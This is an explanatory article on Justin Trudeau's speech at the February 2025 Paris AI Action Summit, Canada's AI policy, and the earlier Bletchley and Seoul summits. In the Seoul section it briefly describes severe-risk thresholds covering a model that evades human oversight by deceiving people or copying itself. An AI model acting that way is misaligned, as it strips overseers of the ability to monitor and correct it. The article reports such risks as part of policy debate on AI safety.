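# Justin Trudeau's remarks at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

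## From Bletchley Park to Paris: the summits and Canada's position before the speech

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Heads of government, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups met there to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, told the summit that AI needs rules so that its gains reach everyone, but that heavy-handed rules would stifle innovation. Canada held the 2025 presidency of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, and so set its agenda for the year. Trudeau had announced five weeks before the summit that he would resign.

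Paris was the third in a series of summits that the British government started to deal with AI safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. By the Paris meeting, the hosts wanted to talk mostly about investment, access and growth.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a British summit on AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Little happened until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to discuss whether AI might threaten humanity's survival. They argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI, and Sunak announced one in June.

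The Bletchley Park summit was held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at the wartime codebreaking centre. The hosts capped the guest list at 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Twenty-eight countries, including Canada, and the European Union endorsed the resulting text.

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are systems such as large language models that can do many kinds of task. The governments warned that people might misuse a model on purpose, or that a model might act against its makers' intentions and escape their control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said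 the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

China's signature mattered as much as the wording. Some members of Sunak's party wanted China kept out, but his team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. Ritchie and colleagues call the outcome a landmark, the first time all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on global AI risk.

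The commitment was loose, though, as the signatories resolved to build a shared scientific picture of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. Firmer results came alongside the declaration. Britain opened the first government AI Safety Institute, with £100 million in funding, to test advanced models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, including Canada but not China, backed cooperation with AI companies on safety testing. The governments also asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI, to lead an international report on the science.

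The Bletchley Declaration also has passages on inclusive economic growth, the digital divide and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. In it, the governments advised one another to consider regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". Canada had therefore already endorsed most of the ideas that Trudeau would take to Paris fifteen months later, though in 2023 they were secondary to catastrophic risk.

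### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and Trudeau joined the other leaders by video link. Ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), which describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". Inclusivity covered the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not, gaps within countries, and the mix of languages and cultures that AI systems serve. China attended the summit but did not sign.

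On paper, that gave growth and access the same standing as safety. In practice, the safety work in Seoul was more specific than anything from Bletchley. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu.ai and Canada's Cohere, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a framework before the Paris summit explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models, at what point it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and how it would keep a model below that point. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk enough.

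The arrangement was weak because it was voluntary and each company would set its own threshold, with advice from governments. Bengio welcomed it but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, wanted the industry to consider every risk but to put most of its effort into the most likely ones, such as disinformation, data security and bias. CSIS found that many of the companies kept their word about the frameworks, but none presented one in Paris, where they chose to promote new products instead.

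On the second day, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, again including Canada, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A model might cross such a threshold if it gave real help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers wanted proposals ready to discuss before the Paris summit. CSIS does not list shared thresholds among that summit's concrete results.

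The network of safety institutes fared better. The UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* describes a further Seoul agreement, under which public institutes would share what they learned about models' abilities and limits, and track harms and incidents. Ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Canada, whose institute was nine days old, was one of them, as the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shows.

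### How France widened the agenda

The summits' names partly reflect their change in focus, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit to the AI Action Summit. CSIS interprets "action" as adoption, and says French President Emmanuel Macron wanted a mood of optimism and opportunity instead of risk management.

France built its programme around five themes, which the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists and the law firm Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* explains. "Public interest AI" meant open infrastructure that people anywhere could build on for social, economic or environmental ends. "Future of work" covered AI that makes workers more productive and better off. "Innovation and culture" was about linking AI firms to the rest of the economy, especially the creative industries. Safety, which had taken up most of the first summit, was now part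 of a single theme, "trust in AI", which aimed to build confidence through scientific agreement on the dangers. The last theme was global governance, and Canada co-chaired the working group that prepared it.

The preparations were also much larger. More than 800 people took part in contact groups from the summer of 2024, and organisers held about 100 events around the world. The summit closed a week that had started with a scientific conference and a weekend of cultural events. On 10 February, the Grand Palais hosted an open forum for companies, researchers, artists and campaigners. The leaders' session took place on 11 February, alongside a business day for companies and investors across town.

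On the eve of the meeting, France was expecting nearly 100 heads of state and government, according to *Trudeau says powering AI without compromising climate change is a G7 priority* (Global News, 2025). CSIS later put the number of heads of state at several dozen, among more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Even with fewer leaders than expected, the summit was much larger than the earlier gathering of 100 people. Caroli thinks the size made agreement much harder but suited France, which wanted investors to notice its AI sector.

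There is a fair case for the wider guest list. Bletchley had drawn mainly on countries with advanced AI of their own, and countries without it have other worries, such as whether they will get to use the technology at all. Many civil society groups objected to the timing of moving safety into the side events, because the most advanced models had become far more capable since Bletchley and, in their view, the risks had grown too. The governments that signed the Paris statement did commend the two earlier summits for their work on safety.

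### The experts' report of January 2025

In late January, shortly before the Paris summit, Bengio's group published its first full report. Ninety-six experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries). The report set out what researchers knew about the risks of general-purpose AI and where they disagreed, but recommended no policies.

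*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described some harms as already well established: scams, intimate images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased output, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy. Developers had ways to reduce all of them, but no combination fully solved the problem. Good statistics were often missing. For example, reports of harm from fake content were common, but nobody could say how common the harm was.

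A second list covered risks for which evidence was only starting to appear: large effects on jobs, AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks, and society losing control of AI systems. Some of the experts thought these dangers were decades off, while others thought society-wide harm could come within a few years.

The evidence behind that second list was uneven. In some experiments, an AI system wrote better plans for producing a biological weapon than human experts with internet access did, and one company raised its own risk rating for its best model from low to medium. Carrying out such a plan would still have required a great deal of skill and equipment. The experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but their views on whether this would happen in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. Many economists expected new jobs to make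 up for some or even all of the job losses.

The report also has chapters on topics closer to the Paris agenda. A few Western countries and China did most of the research and development, largely because poorer countries lacked access to expensive computing power. A handful of companies dominated the market, and energy use was climbing with no clear sign of slowing. Along with its warnings about weapons, the report thus contained support for concerns about who gains from AI, which Trudeau raised in his remarks.

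The "evidence dilemma", as Bengio calls it, makes all this hard for politicians. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late to act. AI moved quickly enough to advance even before the report was published. The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. He had to add a note at the front saying that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished.

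### Canada at the start of 2025

Canada had been involved in international AI policy for longer than most countries. Canada and France, which held the G7 presidency in 2018 and 2019 respectively, used those years to prepare the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for joint projects on trustworthy AI. They launched it in 2020, with centres of expertise in Montréal and Paris. By September 2024 it had 29 members and was merging with the OECD's work on AI.

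That month Macron visited Trudeau in Ottawa, and the two issued a joint declaration that is a useful guide to Trudeau's thinking before Paris (Government of Canada, 2024). They wanted an approach that was both "risk-aware" and "innovation-friendly". They promised to promote access to computing power, including for developing countries, and wrote of inclusive growth, meaning growth that benefits workers, small firms and poorer countries as well as the owners of capital.

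The safety side of the Canadian position was newer and smaller. On 12 November 2024 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives its budget as C$50 million over five years, about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion AI package. Part of the money pays for research that scientists propose themselves, through the research organisation CIFAR. The National Research Council uses the rest for projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity. Nicolas Papernot, a co-director of the research programme, told Global News that the work would build on Bengio's report and look at bias, the robustness of AI systems and leaks of private data. Bias and privacy are both on the report's list of established harms.

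Canada had no AI law to go with the institute. The government had introduced one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022 as the third part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, keep records and disclose key information about them. Companies that failed to do so could have been fined or prosecuted. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced the act.

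The bill stalled in committee. The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024, and no further stage after that. In *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2025), Blair Attard-Frost, a researcher at the University of Toronto, blames the way the government wrote the bill, arguing that officials drafted it largely in private with selected industry representatives, left its scope vague and gave it no independent regulator. Unions, artists' groups and the Assembly of First Nations all objected, and amendments in November 2023 did not win the critics over. Others complained that the government was too slow. The two explanations are compatible, since a bill that needs rewriting in committee takes longer to pass.

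On 6 January 2025, Trudeau's government prorogued Parliament, ending the session. Government bills that have not become law then "cease to exist", as the Speaker's office explains in *Prorogation* (House of Commons of Canada, 2025). Press reports in February still described AIDA as likely to die, but it had lapsed a month earlier. The House could in theory have revived it by a vote in the new session, due to start on 24 March, but Parliament was dissolved for an election on 23 March (House of Commons of Canada, 2025). When Trudeau went to Paris in February to argue for AI rules, Canada therefore had a voluntary code of conduct but no AI statute.

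On 6 January 2025, in the same statement that announced prorogation, Trudeau said he would step down as Liberal leader and prime minister once the party had chosen a successor. Policy Magazine's *Prime Minister Justin Trudeau’s Resignation Announcement* (2025) prints the statement in full. He had been in office for nine years, and DW (2025) reported that, after a run of bad polls, more and more of his own members of parliament were urging him to go.

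Canada would keep the G7 presidency whoever was prime minister, and the leaders' summit was not until June. On 5 February, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) announced a trip to Paris and Brussels from 8 to 12 February, including a keynote speech at the AI summit on developing the technology "responsibly and safely". Rather more of the announcement was about jobs, productivity and economic security.

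## What Trudeau said in Paris

Trudeau spoke on Monday 10 February 2025, the first day of the summit. Some accounts give 11 February, but documents from that week point to the Monday. The Prime Minister's Office (2025) listed remarks by him on the 10th at a session on sustainable AI and energy. The session's host, Project Syndicate, scheduled his keynote for 3:50 pm and the next panel for 3:55. A press photograph with Karadeglija's *Trudeau in Paris to attend second day of global AI summit* (2025) shows him speaking at the Grand Palais that Monday. For 11 February, the Prime Minister's Office listed only his attendance at the plenary and the group photograph, and press reports do not quote him speaking at the plenary.

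No full transcript or recording of the speech seems to be available, although Project Syndicate planned to broadcast the session live. Any account of it depends on the passages that reporters quoted. These total a little under 400 words, or two and a half to three minutes of speaking. If Trudeau kept to his five minutes, reporters quoted about half the speech.

He also talked about AI on other occasions that week, and some reports conflate them. On Friday 7 February he took questions at a closed meeting of business leaders in Toronto. On Sunday 9 February, according to the Prime Minister's Office, he joined a roundtable hosted by Canada's ambassador to France, Stéphane Dion, and spoke at the close of a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI. He also appeared with Macron that day.

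### The harms he named

Western Standard's *Trudeau warns AI polluting social media with 'empty slop and cunning disinformation'* has the longest run of quotations. "Slop" commonly means low-quality text and images that people churn out with AI. It crowds out better material even when nobody intends to deceive, whereas disinformation is false content spread deliberately. Trudeau wanted to keep both off social media. He feared that AI would otherwise push citizens "further towards cynicism, populism, hopelessness, and hatred".

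Trudeau had explained his thinking more fully at a private session in Toronto. *Trudeau says Trump administration ‘prolific users’ of disinformation, leaked audio reveals* (Hemmadi, 2025), published by the Canadian business news site The Logic, reports on a recording of the session. Trudeau said social media fed people content so aggressively that their opinions had become part of their identity, which made it hard to change minds with facts. He said the new US administration used disinformation for political purposes, and noted that "all the tech bros" had sat in the front row at Donald Trump's inauguration. In his view, the resulting division made the world's richest people and companies richer at the expense of communities.

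In private, Trudeau tied disinformation to concentrated wealth and said whom he meant. The quoted parts of the Paris speech include both complaints but don't name Trump or any owner of a technology company. They also include no evidence of how much damage AI-made falsehoods were doing. The experts' report of January had found few good statistics on that question.

The other harms were economic. Hemmadi (2025), in *U.S. claims AI for its own as Canada makes push*, reports that Trudeau cited possible job losses, but does not quote him on how many jobs or whose. Trudeau also warned of a wider gap between "the haves, the have-nots, and the have-yachts".

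### Who should gain

In response to that gap, Trudeau wanted to put AI "in service of the middle-class", so that people could work smarter instead of harder and get more done with less. He wanted AI to make everyday life easier, and to do more than imitate what artists and builders already do well. He said the profits and power that came with the technology should be "fairly shared".

If AI lets one employee do the work of two, that employee might get better pay or a shorter week, or the employer might dismiss the other employee and keep the savings. Both outcomes count as doing more with less. Which one people get depends on things like taxes, wage bargaining and competition between firms. Trudeau said which outcome he wanted, but in the reported passages he didn't mention any of these factors or propose a way to bring that outcome about.

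In the same week as Trudeau's remark about artists, 14 publishers, including the owner of the Toronto Star, sued Cohere for copyright infringement, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. Cohere had been part of the Canadian delegation in Paris and had signed Canada's voluntary code of conduct on AI, which does not mention copyright.

In the most widely quoted line of the speech, Trudeau said AI should serve everyone "in both high and low income countries", and not just a shrinking group of "ultrarich oligarchs" who cared only about their stock portfolios. He had explained why on Sunday, in remarks that Global News reported. AI would change the world as electricity had, he said, but parts of the world still had no electricity. If AI spread as slowly, the consequences would be worse, both for the people who went without it and for everyone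 else, who would have to live with "the divisions and conflicts that will result".

This gives rich countries a selfish reason to share, which is probably more persuasive than an appeal to their generosity. The comparison with electricity is imperfect because electricity needs wires to every house, while anyone with a phone and a connection can use an AI system that runs on another continent. AI may well spread faster than power grids did, but the people who still lack electricity will mostly lack AI too. A country that only rents AI from abroad also sends much of the profit abroad, which is a problem if the aim is to share profits and power as well as access.

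MobileSyrup's *Trudeau says nuclear energy a solution for AI at Paris AI summit* (2025) questioned whether generative AI had many benefits to share, citing blunders such as a Google search feature that told people to put glue on pizza. Those mistakes came from early products and are weak evidence about later ones. The article's stronger point was that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. Poorer countries were therefore already part of the AI industry, but access to the technology would not by itself improve the terms of their involvement.

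### Guardrails, but which ones?

Trudeau told the audience that AI needed guardrails, transparency and accountability, but that the aim was not to stop progress, according to the Canadian Press report *AI shouldn’t only benefit ultra-wealthy ‘oligarchs,’ Trudeau tells global AI summit* (CFJC Today, 2025). Hemmadi quotes him as also wanting to avoid "heavy-handed regulation that stifles innovation".

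The reports do not attribute any specific guardrail to him, such as labels on AI-generated images, tests before a company releases a model, or a right to sue when an AI system does harm. He gave no example of a heavy-handed rule either, so both supporters of the EU's AI Act and people who wanted it repealed could have agreed with that sentence.

Trudeau said governments should write the rules together with companies and developers, so that the laws would not be too restrictive or already out of date when they took effect. There is good reason to involve the people who build AI systems, since they know the most about them. But they also have the most to gain from weak rules, and industry's part in drafting AIDA drew criticism. Trudeau did include civil society, along with governments and business, among those who should think about AI's effects.

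Trudeau could have named one of AIDA's duties in a sentence, even though he no longer had a bill to promote and five minutes was too short to set out a law.

### The worry about censorship

One objection to talk of what governments "cannot let" AI do to social media is that for the state to keep disinformation off the internet, somebody has to decide what counts as disinformation, and politicians are tempted to include whatever their opponents say. Critics could point to Trudeau's own words. In Paris he listed populism next to hatred, though plenty of voters support populist parties. In Toronto he had accused a foreign government of spreading disinformation, and in the same answer he described the Conservatives' plan to stop funding the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation as a symptom of a world trying "to fragment people".

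Parts of the speech do answer the objection. In the reported passages, Trudeau did not ask for anything to be removed, and he made companies and civil society responsible along with governments. His warning about heavy-handed rules doesn't help answer the objection, because the reason he gave was innovation, not free speech. Transparency could mean telling people that a machine made a video, which leaves them free to watch it. In Toronto he had said that AI should help citizens "make more informed choices", which also suggests better information more than bans.

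Trudeau's government has a mixed record on disinformation. Its proposed Online Harms Act would have required platforms to remove some kinds of content. The bill left out disinformation, even though some experts wanted it included. But the government had used the rise of disinformation to justify the Online News Act, which makes technology firms pay publishers for news on their platforms. Meta responded by effectively banning news from its platforms in Canada, which made some reliable information harder to find.

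### "Power, adopt, and share"

Trudeau used the speech to explain what Canada would do about AI as chair of the G7. At the end of the trip, the Prime Minister's Office summarised the programme by saying that Canada would work to "responsibly power, adopt, and share AI".

For Trudeau, powering AI meant helping partner countries find clean and reliable electricity for it, and using AI to make power grids more reliable. Adopting AI meant that small and medium-sized businesses would use it to raise their productivity. Sharing AI meant spreading the technology to the rest of the world so that prosperity "remains inclusive".

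These aims fit his argument about who should gain from AI. Small firms are a large part of the economy he wanted it to serve, and the promise to share addresses his concern about countries without access. He had told the summit that AI needed regulation if its benefits were to reach everyone, but the programme deals with energy, business and access, and its only suggestion of regulation is the word "responsibly". When announced in February, it had no budget, targets or deadlines.

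It also needed agreement from governments that wanted different things. Hemmadi points out that Canada would have to bring the United States and France together, and that Trump had rejected the leaders' joint statement the last time Canada chaired the G7, in 2018.

### The case for nuclear power

In his reported remarks, Trudeau was most specific about energy. At Sunday's roundtable, he told officials and representatives of Amazon, Dell and IBM that nuclear technologies would be "a crucial part of the solution". He wanted the infrastructure built as fast as AI was developing, and "just as much thought" put into reducing AI's electricity use.

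In his best-known statement on the subject, Trudeau went further, saying that as an environmentalist he considered the debate over and that large nuclear reactors had to be part of the answer. Otherwise, he said, "coal-powered AI from other parts of the world" would shape the coming decades for the worse.

Trudeau most likely said this in Monday's keynote, where it would have suited a session on AI's energy use. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he said it to summit attendees, along with lines from his investment pitch. Global News and MobileSyrup quote different words about nuclear power from Sunday's roundtable. CFJC Today prints the statement straight after a sentence about the roundtable, which suggests he said it there. The date makes little difference because his position was the same on both days.

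He had taken that position before. Leader Spirit reported that in November 2024 he told business executives in Lima that nobody had properly understood how much energy AI would need. He promoted Canada's reactors and uranium as a response, treating nuclear power as an export as well as a climate policy.

The argument works only if companies will build the AI anyway. In that case, a country that turns down a data centre for lack of clean power prevents no emissions, because the data centre goes elsewhere and may run on coal. That is plausible, but it does not show that the clean power has to be nuclear. Canada's own grid is clean mainly because of hydroelectric dams. A large reactor also often takes a decade or more to plan and build, and Trudeau was asking for infrastructure that kept pace with AI. France was better placed because it already had reactors running and, by Macron's account,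 electricity to spare.

### The pitch to investors

Trudeau also promoted Canada to the audience. He said it had critical minerals, semiconductor expertise and "one of the world's cleanest electricity grids", and that its freezing winters meant half-price cooling for data centres. He also said Canadians were reasonable and "always polite", which got a laugh.

Hemmadi reports that the Liberal government had proposed C$15 billion in financing to attract investors in data centres, and was already spending C$2 billion on a programme to increase Canada's computing capacity.

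The same Monday, Trudeau met the heads of several AI companies. The Prime Minister's Office names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Rene Haas of the chip designer Arm, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and Octave Klaba, founder of the French cloud company OVHCloud. Trudeau told them about Canada's researchers, start-ups, energy supply and commitment to an ethical approach. He met more than a dozen such executives during the visit.

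A government can court an industry and still want to tax or regulate it, so Trudeau's bid for data centres does not strictly contradict his remark about oligarchs. But Canada was competing with other countries for those data centres, which gave it a reason to keep its rules light. Trudeau does not address that pressure in any of the reported passages.

Trade gave the pitch some urgency. On the Sunday, Trump had said he would put 25 percent tariffs on all steel and aluminium imports, including Canada's, and repeated that he wanted Canada to become the 51st state (Karadeglija, 2025). The next day, Trudeau called Canada a reliable and trustworthy partner, an implicit contrast with the United States. In the official summary of the trip, he said this had been his "one message" in Paris and Brussels, and he did not mention guardrails.

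### Bengio, Hinton and the larger risks

Trudeau also praised Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, three scientists who work in Canada. Bengio had just published the international report on AI safety. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, including that people could lose control of it. Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, does not share their alarm. CFJC Today describes the praise as part of Trudeau's effort to promote Canada as a place to invest, and does not mention him repeating any of Bengio's or Hinton's warnings.

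The other reported passages also do not mention biological weapons, AI-assisted hacking or loss of human control. The closest is a remark that countries should work with like-minded partners and keep in mind "the requirements to keep people safe". Hemmadi does not say on what occasion Trudeau made it. Global News uses the word "catastrophic" in its coverage of his trip, but to paraphrase what he said about countries that get AI too late. The Bletchley Declaration had used the word to describe what the most capable models might do.

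About half of the speech is missing, so we can't conclude that he ignored these risks. A reporter with limited space will quote "have-yachts" over a sentence about testing models. The session was also about energy, so he might have left loss of control for another day even if it worried him a great deal. His government had opened a safety institute only three months earlier, and the official summary of the trip mentions it in the background notes, below the passages on energy, small businesses and investment.

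## The second day: rival speeches, the Paris statement and the AI treaty

On Tuesday 11 February the heads of government met in the Grand Palais, with Trudeau in the audience. The speakers included US vice-president JD Vance, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit. Macron had made his main pitch on Monday evening and spoke again at the end of Tuesday's meeting. Trudeau's view of regulation fell between Vance's and von der Leyen's, but he and Vance held opposite views on disinformation.

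### How much regulation

Vance began by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He was deliberately distancing himself from Bletchley Park and from the speech of his predecessor, Kamala Harris, according to the New York Times report *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025). In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he promises that American AI will remain the world's standard, that rules will stay light, that AI will be free of ideological bias, and that workers will benefit. He said too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

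Trudeau had said something similar about heavy-handed rules, but Vance argued the point more fully. Large companies can afford to comply with rules, but small ones may not be able to. His example was the EU's data protection law, which he said had led some firms to block European users. He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. That is a fair question for Trudeau, who wanted to write the rules with industry. Vance's argument is weaker against rules that cover only the few most expensive models, because those rules would not affect start-ups.

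Vance also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He named only European laws, but Canada's Online News Act, which makes American platforms pay publishers, is a similar measure.

Von der Leyen defended the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that puts stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Its first bans had taken effect nine days earlier. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said the Act gives 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones, an argument that might appeal to businesses. She also promised to cut red tape.

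Macron was blunter about European slowness. On Monday evening, in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he promised simpler rules and a "Notre-Dame" approach to data centres, modelled on the cathedral's rebuilding, with a fixed deadline, streamlined procedures and somebody in charge. In his closing address on Tuesday, after Vance had left, he again favoured less red tape but said that people would not trust AI without regulation, as DW reported.

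Of the four, Macron was the closest to Trudeau's position, unsurprisingly given their joint declaration the previous September. BetaKit took Trudeau's remarks and Canada's signatures in Paris as a sign that Canada was siding with the EU. The signatures support that reading, but Trudeau, unlike von der Leyen, had no AI law to defend.

Two Canadian technology leaders disagreed about Vance's speech. Harley Finkelstein, president of the e-commerce company Shopify, reposted it with the comment "He nails it. Optimism over fear." Sara Hooker, vice-president of research at Cohere, was more guarded. She saw the speech as part of a wider trend and remarked that even the EU seemed anxious to balance safety with innovation. Judging by von der Leyen's speech, she was right about the EU. She also thought the summit had divided along national lines instead of producing global collaboration. Two posts are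 too few to show what the industry thought.

### Disinformation and jobs

On Monday Trudeau had wanted to keep AI-made disinformation off social media. On Tuesday Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for policing "so-called misinformation". He said protecting a child from an online predator was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation.

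This is the plainest form of the censorship objection to Trudeau's speech. The objection has force when a government wants to remove what a person has written, but less when thousands of fake accounts post machine-written text, because no citizen is expressing an opinion there. Somebody still has to work out which accounts are fake, however. Modi named disinformation and deepfakes among the problems that governments had to address.

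Vance and Trudeau were both suspicious of large technology companies. Trudeau objected to wealth and power being held by a few owners, while Vance feared that "massive players" would use AI to censor people or control their thoughts.

Trudeau was gloomier about jobs than Vance. He had raised the possibility of losses, whereas Vance said AI would never replace human beings and expected workers to get higher wages. Modi argued from history that technology changes the nature of work without making it disappear, and that countries should therefore invest in retraining. Vance also promised American workers a say in major federal decisions. The promise was vague, but it was closer to a mechanism than what Trudeau offered in his reported remarks.

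### Electricity and money

Vance, Modi and Macron all agreed with Trudeau that AI would need a great deal of power. Vance said the future belonged to those who built things, starting with "reliable power plants", and accused friendly countries of driving reliable power off their grids. Modi wanted green power and smaller, more efficient models, and pointed out that a human brain writes poetry on less power than most lightbulbs.

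Macron promoted France as a place to build data centres. He said nuclear plants supplied more than 75 percent of the country's electricity and that it had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. France had also identified 35 sites for data centres. He answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug", and announced €109 billion in private investment. According to Hemmadi, €20 billion of that came from Brookfield Asset Management of Toronto, so a Canadian firm was funding data centres in France while Trudeau was in Paris promoting Canada as a place to build them.

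Von der Leyen's figure was larger still, with €150 billion pledged by companies and investors and another €50 billion that she added through a new initiative called InvestAI. A further scheme put €10 billion into 12 "AI factories", where start-ups and scientists could use public supercomputers. She wanted every company, including small ones, to have access to computing power. Trudeau shared her concern for small firms but backed it with far less money.

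Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a think tank critical of the industry, questioned whether more power was the answer when she addressed the summit's sustainability forum the same day. Myers West (2025) cited an estimate that electricity demand from European data centres could rise by up to 160 percent by 2030. She called nuclear energy "largely a dangerous distraction", because small modular reactors would take too long and reviving closed plants had safety risks. Her objections are a problem for Trudeau, who was asking for new reactors, but they don't count against those already running in France. She wanted governments to restrain the building of AI infrastructure, an option that Trudeau's argument about coal-powered competitors had ruled out.

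### Access for poorer countries

Modi, speaking as the leader of a developing country, asked for what Trudeau had asked for on Monday. He said that governing AI also meant making sure that everyone could use it, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. According to the text on the Indian prime minister's website, PM India, he called for open-source systems, which anyone may use and adapt, and data sets free of bias. He also offered to share India's experience of pooling computing power with private companies and letting start-ups and researchers use it cheaply.

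Modi had started his speech with bias. He said that an AI app asked for a picture of someone writing with their left hand will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed people dominate the training data. AI may similarly misrepresent a country whose languages and habits are rare in the data, even after that country gets access to it. Trudeau's comparison of AI with electricity did not address this problem.

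Modi also wanted the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had founded, to become "truly global", as reported in StratNews Global's *Global Partnership For AI Should Be More Inclusive Of The Global South*. France launched a foundation, Current AI, with an initial $400 million to pay for open data sets and tools. Von der Leyen endorsed the foundation. The governments that backed it at the launch included India, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile, but not Canada.

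### What Canada signed: the Paris statement

The AI Action Summit ended with the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Fifty-eight countries signed it, including Canada, China, India and Japan, along with the EU and the African Union Commission.

The signatories set themselves six priorities: widening access to AI; keeping it open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; using AI in ways that were good for workers and growth; making it sustainable; and cooperating better on governing it. Nearly all of these overlapped with Trudeau's own themes. The line about market concentration made a similar point to his complaint about oligarchs, in more diplomatic language.

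Energy and jobs got more attention than at the earlier summits. Governments noted that this was the first summit to discuss AI's energy use, and welcomed an observatory on it with the International Energy Agency. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. These are sensible first steps when good figures are scarce, but they don't commit anyone to using less electricity or protecting workers.

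The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph, the fifth of six. In it the governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". Those risks include disinformation, the harm Trudeau had stressed most.

The Bletchley Declaration was mainly about the dangers of the most capable models, including catastrophic harm and loss of control. The Paris statement mentions none of these dangers. It also omits Bengio's report and the shared thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had wanted to discuss by the time of the Paris summit. The word "safe" appears mostly as part of a list of adjectives.

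The Prime Minister's Office said that the statement highlighted alignment with the work of the network of safety institutes, but the English text it released does not mention the institutes.

### Why the US and Britain refused

The US government gave no reasons for not signing the statement, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, but Vance's speech suggests some. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusivity had put Washington off. China's signature may also have discouraged the US, since Vance had warned in his speech that working with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term".

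A British government spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that the government agreed with much of the Paris statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans.

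Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found it hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words ministers had wanted removed, and the minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July, Lord Effingham asked a similar question, and another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the February explanation almost word for word.

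Britain said the statement was too weak, while the Americans seem to have disliked it for doing too much. The British reason is believable, because the text contains little on security. But Britain could have signed it and asked for a better one later, so a wish to stay close to Washington probably played some part. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, took that view in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that Britain was risking its credibility on safe AI.

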